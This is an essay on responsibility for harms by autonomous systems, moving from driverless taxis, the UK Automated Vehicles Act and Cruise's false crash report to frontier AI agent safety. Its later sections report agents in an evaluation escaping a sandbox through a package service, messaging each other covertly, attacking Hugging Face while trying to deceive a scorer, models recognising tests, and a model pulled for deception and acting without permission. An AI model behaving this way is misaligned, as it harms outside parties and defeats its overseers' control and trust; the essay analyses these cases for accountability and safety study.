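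Kiener and Goetze would ask much the same of these engineers, for different reasons. Kiener thinks the engineers are already responsible because they contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against. Goetze thinks their connection with the taxi gives them a reason to take on duties they would have had if they had been personally responsible.

Goetze also says that the reason is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. Oddly, this implies that an engineer who loves her work would owe the shopfitter more than a colleague who did the same job only for the salary. Goetze can partly avoid this implication by appealing to professional duty, since both engineers were well placed to anticipate harm and can help correct the software.

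### Three versions of the accident

The table applies these philosophers' accounts to the mirror case, which none of them discusses, and to two variations. In the first, the company released the taxis only to beat a rival. In the second, it had good but misleading evidence that the risk was acceptable.

| Account | Acceptable risk, released to reduce injuries | Acceptable risk, released only to beat a rival | Unacceptable risk, despite good evidence |
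|---|---|---|---|
| Gap view | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Blameless accident | Blameless accident | Control gap, with blame unless ignorance excuses the enablers |
| Porter | Delegators must justify their decision but are not to blame | Delegators are to blame if their motive decides the matter | Delegators must justify their decision, and blame depends on whether the purpose justified the risk |
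| Kiener | Contributors must answer but are not to blame | Contributors must answer, which may reveal a fault | Contributors must answer but are not to blame |
| Goetze | Engineers should take responsibility without blame | The same | The same |

On all of these accounts, nobody is to blame in the first version, but the accounts differ on whether the shopfitter has a claim on people who did nothing wrong. Kiener's reason for thinking he does is the most convincing, because it applies equally to a human driver and does not depend on finding a hidden fault. But the shopfitter still needs to know which of the many contributors will answer him.

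*Agency and Architectural Limits*, a 2026 preprint, calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", arguing that a machine that cannot bear responsibility cannot take any away from people. On this view, designers remain responsible for the architecture, deployers for where they use the system and operators for checking what it does. However, showing that a machine cannot be responsible does not show that some person is. When a falling tree does damage, for example, sometimes nobody is responsible. It can also be unfair to make operators responsible for checking a system if they have no real opportunity to correct it.

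### Operators who absorb the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

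Suppose the taxi company puts a supervisor in each car and tells her to brake if the software makes a mistake. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 16 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If an alert sounds a second and a half before a collision, the car is 21 metres away, and she has about a third of a second to look up, understand the scene and press the brake. Hardly anyone could do that, but the company's records would still show that a human was in charge and failed to act.

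Kiener's account offers her only partial protection. Kiener says users of autonomous vehicles have a duty to stay alert and take over when necessary, so she might well have to answer for a collision. She could truthfully reply that she had no time to take over. But an official or journalist who cannot question hundreds of engineers may question her alone, and people may then mistake her duty to explain for an admission of fault.

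People do not always put the blame on the operator. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that laypeople distribute responsibility across networks of people and AI systems. Some operators who are blamed also did have control. The operator in the Tempe crash may have borne more than her share of the consequences, but it is hard to call her blameless, because investigators found that she was streaming a television show.

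### The Automated Vehicles Act

Lawmakers can reduce these problems by deciding before an accident who must answer for it. Legal duties can solve the practical problem of having too many people who might answer, although, as Goetze stresses, legal liability does not settle who is to blame.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by requiring each authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually a manufacturer or software developer. The entity must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and it is responsible for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally. A licensed operator also has duties when the vehicle runs with nobody on board or nearby who could take over. The shopfitter would therefore not have to work out which engineer to approach.

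The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with them than without them. A fleet that merely matched average human drivers would fall short of the careful and competent standard. Very safe taxis could meet that standard and still increase the number of road injuries if they mainly replaced train journeys.

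Someone in the driving seat who could take control is called the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, she generally has immunity from prosecution for how it drives. She must take over if the car signals her to, but the signal must give her enough time to respond. She can lose her immunity if she ignores a proper signal. These rules make it harder to use her as a moral crumple zone, though she keeps some other duties, such as having insurance.

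Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays a person injured by an insured automated vehicle that was driving itself, even if nobody has been found to be at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault. The injured person might receive less if their own carelessness contributed to the accident. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame or liability.

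The Act's criminal offences concern what companies tell the authorities. A company can commit an offence by giving false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety, or by withholding relevant information. The penalties are heavier if a related danger leads to death or serious injury. If the taxi company had staged a crossing with a mirror, seen the taxi fail to stop and left the result out of its application, it could be guilty even if none of its taxis had yet encountered a mirror on the street. If it had disclosed everything it was required to, the collision alone would not make it guilty of this offence.

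These offences are less effective against a company that never looked for hazards, because it cannot withhold test results it does not have. Regulators therefore also need to require companies to look for them.

Most of this system depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to permit small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, companies in 2026 are still preparing for the main authorisation scheme.

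### The Cruise incident

An accident in San Francisco shows that a company's account of a collision can become a more serious legal problem than the collision itself. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull to the side of the road.

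Cruise had a good defence for the second impact, because the human driver had caused the first and there was very little time to avoid the second. The dragging was much harder to defend. The software had wrongly concluded that something had struck the side of the car, so it carried out a manoeuvre meant for minor collisions while the woman was underneath. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash.

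Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to the federal road safety agency. California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying, among other reasons, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a criminal case about the report rather than the car's driving, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, under terms that let it avoid a trial if it met certain conditions.

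A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff had planned to show a video of the accident without describing it, but internet problems interfered, and they did not mention the dragging. Because so many people knew, each could assume that someone else would make sure the regulators understood what had happened.

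Kiener's account explains why this was wrong whether or not Cruise was at fault for the accident. The company had a duty to guard against running people over, and its car had contributed to the woman's injuries, so it owed her and the authorities a truthful answer. American prosecutors could punish the false report only after the accident led to an investigation. The British offences can also apply earlier, to what a company tells the government when seeking permission to put its cars on the road.

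## Confidence in general-purpose AI agents

An AI *agent* can do many different jobs, unlike a driverless taxi, which does only one. It consists of a language model, a program that produces text and code in answer to requests, and tools that let it run software, search the web or edit files. The same agent might correct an accountant's spreadsheet and change a hospital's firewall settings. Its developers, like those of a driverless taxi, have to decide whether their evidence justifies putting it into use, but the methods that engineers developed for vehicles are less helpful for agents.

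### Why the methods for vehicles transfer poorly

The taxi company could describe its operational design domain in terms of streets, speeds and weather, but Dykstra (2026) explains in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's behaviour may depend on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools available, earlier exchanges and the state of other computer systems. A developer can restrict the tools, but it is hard to list everything an agent could do with even a few of them. Outsiders can also mislead an agent deliberately by planting instructions in something it will read, such as a web page, whereas a reflective lorry that misleads a taxi is an accidental hazard.

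Failure rates are also harder to estimate for general-purpose agents than for self-driving cars. Suppose an agent completes three million tasks without causing serious harm. The formula for failure-free driving then gives 95% confidence that it causes such harm in fewer than one task in a million. But tasks can range from translating a sentence to working on a company's network for a week, so a rate per task is much less informative than a rate per kilometre. The rate also depends on what people ask for. If someone discovers a request that makes the agent do damage, they can send it a thousand times the same day, and the three million harmless tasks can't be used to predict how often that will happen.

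In aviation and the car industry, standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262 tell developers how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by Californian and European law, draws on "emerging" standards such as ISO 42001. ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, and a company could follow it without showing that a particular model had passed enough tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) addresses the problem by reconsidering the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI in light of their use in safety-critical industries. Habli also co-wrote the 2018 paper on causal and epistemic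 control.

### Arguing that a model cannot cause the harm

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, that safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to. Barrett and colleagues call these *inability*, *control* and *trustworthiness* arguments. Their example is an inability argument about cyberattacks, whose top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without its safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

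Inability arguments are attractive because they don't require anyone to understand how the model works inside. If a taxi's motor can't move it faster than walking pace, pedestrians are fairly safe even if its software is bad.

The evidence that a model lacks a capability usually consists of difficult tasks it has failed. The main reason to doubt this evidence is that the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at an attack on each attempt. It has a 61% chance of failing 50 tests in a row, but someone who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. An attacker may also give the model better instructions, more computing time or better tools than the testers did.

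Developers try to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability by testing it with some safeguards switched off and with ample computing time. If the model turns out to have the ability, they have been running a dangerous system with reduced safeguards, and other people's safety depends on how well the test is isolated.

An inability argument also stops working once a model becomes capable enough. OpenAI has determined that its Astra models may have a "critical" level of cyber capability, so any argument that they pose no serious cyber risk now has to rely on safeguards or on the models' behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI still had many Astra workloads on hold until they could meet stricter security requirements.

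### Tests that a model recognises

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

How much test recognition matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer sees misbehaviour in 4% of tests, and the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises. If it recognises 2% of the tests, it misbehaves in 4.1% of the others. If it recognises 20.6%, that rate is 5%, which is not much worse. But if it recognises 90%, the rate is 40%, ten times the developer's figure. The upward trend in recognition is therefore more worrying than the figure of 20.6% itself. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning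 them in its written reasoning, in which case researchers who rely on that reasoning will underestimate recognition.

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should track recognition and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also said that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training might teach the model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, and people monitoring that reasoning would miss them.

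### How to count cheating

Results can also depend on how researchers score them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

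More tests of the same kind would not settle which figure to use, because the disagreement is about what counts as success. If a developer claimed that the model could not do 80 hours of skilled work unaided, two of the figures would support the claim and the third would contradict it.

How evaluators should score cheating depends on the claim they are testing. A company that wants an agent to write reliable software should count cheating as failure. But cheating may be the most important result when the claim is that a model cannot break into computers, because a model that gets its marks by breaking into the marking system has shown that it can, even though it failed the exercise.

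### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave them fewer safeguards than the models it sells and ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to have no internet access. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible by mistake.

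METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

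METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to work out the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had done so legitimately, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not included that check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores. In this case, awareness of being tested made the agents' behaviour worse. A few agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and took no part.

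METR also found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. An inability argument based on tests of single agents would therefore have underestimated the group's abilities.

### What OpenAI believed about the sandbox

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they got software packages through a service that had one. OpenAI's confidence in the sandbox therefore depended on the assumption that the agents could not use this service for anything else. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to escape the sandbox.

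No tester can prove that a piece of software has no unknown flaws. But OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how good its models were at exploiting flaws. If they were good at it, the sandbox was in doubt, and OpenAI could not assume the answer before it had the results. It also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left messages for one another through the package service, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
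| 27 June | After an alert, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service to exchange messages and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level | OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
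| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day |

By 5 July, OpenAI had direct evidence against the claim that the sandbox would contain its agents. It fixed the flaws it had found, but two days was very little time to establish that there were no others. As with the builder who digs without a plan of the gas pipes, it was enough for OpenAI to foresee that agents might get out again, even if it did not foresee this particular attack.

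OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but did not use it in these evaluations. According to OpenAI's own later analysis, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the system it had in July might have done less well.

The technical report adds that the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July did not realise that the agents had a message board, or how significant their communication was. Responders had already connected the messages with ExploitGym on 27 June, eight days before OpenAI took the service offline, which weakens this excuse. The published accounts don't show what each person had been told, so they are better evidence that OpenAI passed on warnings badly than that any particular employee was to blame.

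OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how far the company fell short. The shorter one says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have". Both say this with the benefit of hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

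One of the outside investigators later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise is some evidence that OpenAI could not reasonably have predicted the attack's scale or form. It is much weaker evidence about whether staff who had seen agents reach the internet in May should have expected another escape.

### What OpenAI had to answer for

On Kiener's account, OpenAI owed Hugging Face an answer even if nobody was to blame, because its agents did the damage and it had a duty to guard against this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day that it was likely involved, and made a public disclosure on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike Cruise, which left the worst part of its accident out of its first report, OpenAI later published details of warnings it had not acted on.

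Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

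The review's scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR therefore provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI for how staff handled the warnings, which matters most for blame. The security company CrowdStrike also helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it did so as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

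METR's staff also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the analysis on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, whose inquiry into the Tempe crash covered Uber's management as well as its software.

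METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. In a more thorough investigation, they could also remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

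### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

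The taxi company wrote its safety case for the release of its cars. A safety case written only for release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never intended for public release. The warnings in May came from training runs, which the proposal covers, but the attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only to training would not have covered it. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, either inside or outside the company.

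According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the proposal would also require several senior managers to review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would be part of their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

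This would make it easier to find the people who should answer for a failure. It could also reward managers for not looking for problems, unless they get credit in their reviews for raising doubts. Several vetoes are safer than one, but the managers all work for the same company and may share its assumptions.

Dykstra thinks that developers will never fully understand such systems, but that their partial understanding should at least be *accountable*. For this, developers must state the limits and assumptions of their understanding, provide evidence others can inspect, make someone responsible and keep a visible record of what remains unknown. They must also keep the information up to date, and people must be able to act on it. Dykstra proposes measuring *invalidation latency*, which is roughly how long it takes to withdraw a claim after one of its assumptions fails. In OpenAI's case, agents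 had used the package service to reach the internet by 26 May, and OpenAI took the service offline 40 days later, on 5 July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed why developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

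A further incident supports that conclusion. On 20 September, another model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would limit the damage from another escape only if someone noticed the escape.

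### Who checks the developer

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's willingness to give up a product suggests that it takes its tests seriously. But outsiders cannot tell from one cancelled release whether the tests would catch every model that should be held back.

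The internal advisory group and the board committee that oversee OpenAI's safety decisions do not provide an outside check either. The committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, may be more detached than the managers who want to release a model, but it is still part of the organisation whose judgement is in question. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in a safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

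Developers have begun to ask for common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what a model can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Such a body could help settle how much assurance is enough, but someone independent would still need to check whether the companies follow the standard they wrote.

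OpenAI's leaders have since suggested how such a standard might work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. These levels would depend on how capable the model is, unlike those for aircraft software, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

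OpenAI favours basing the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. In the ExploitGym tests, agents that did more of this reasoning were more likely to join the message board, so perplexity could miss a change that makes a model more dangerous. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.
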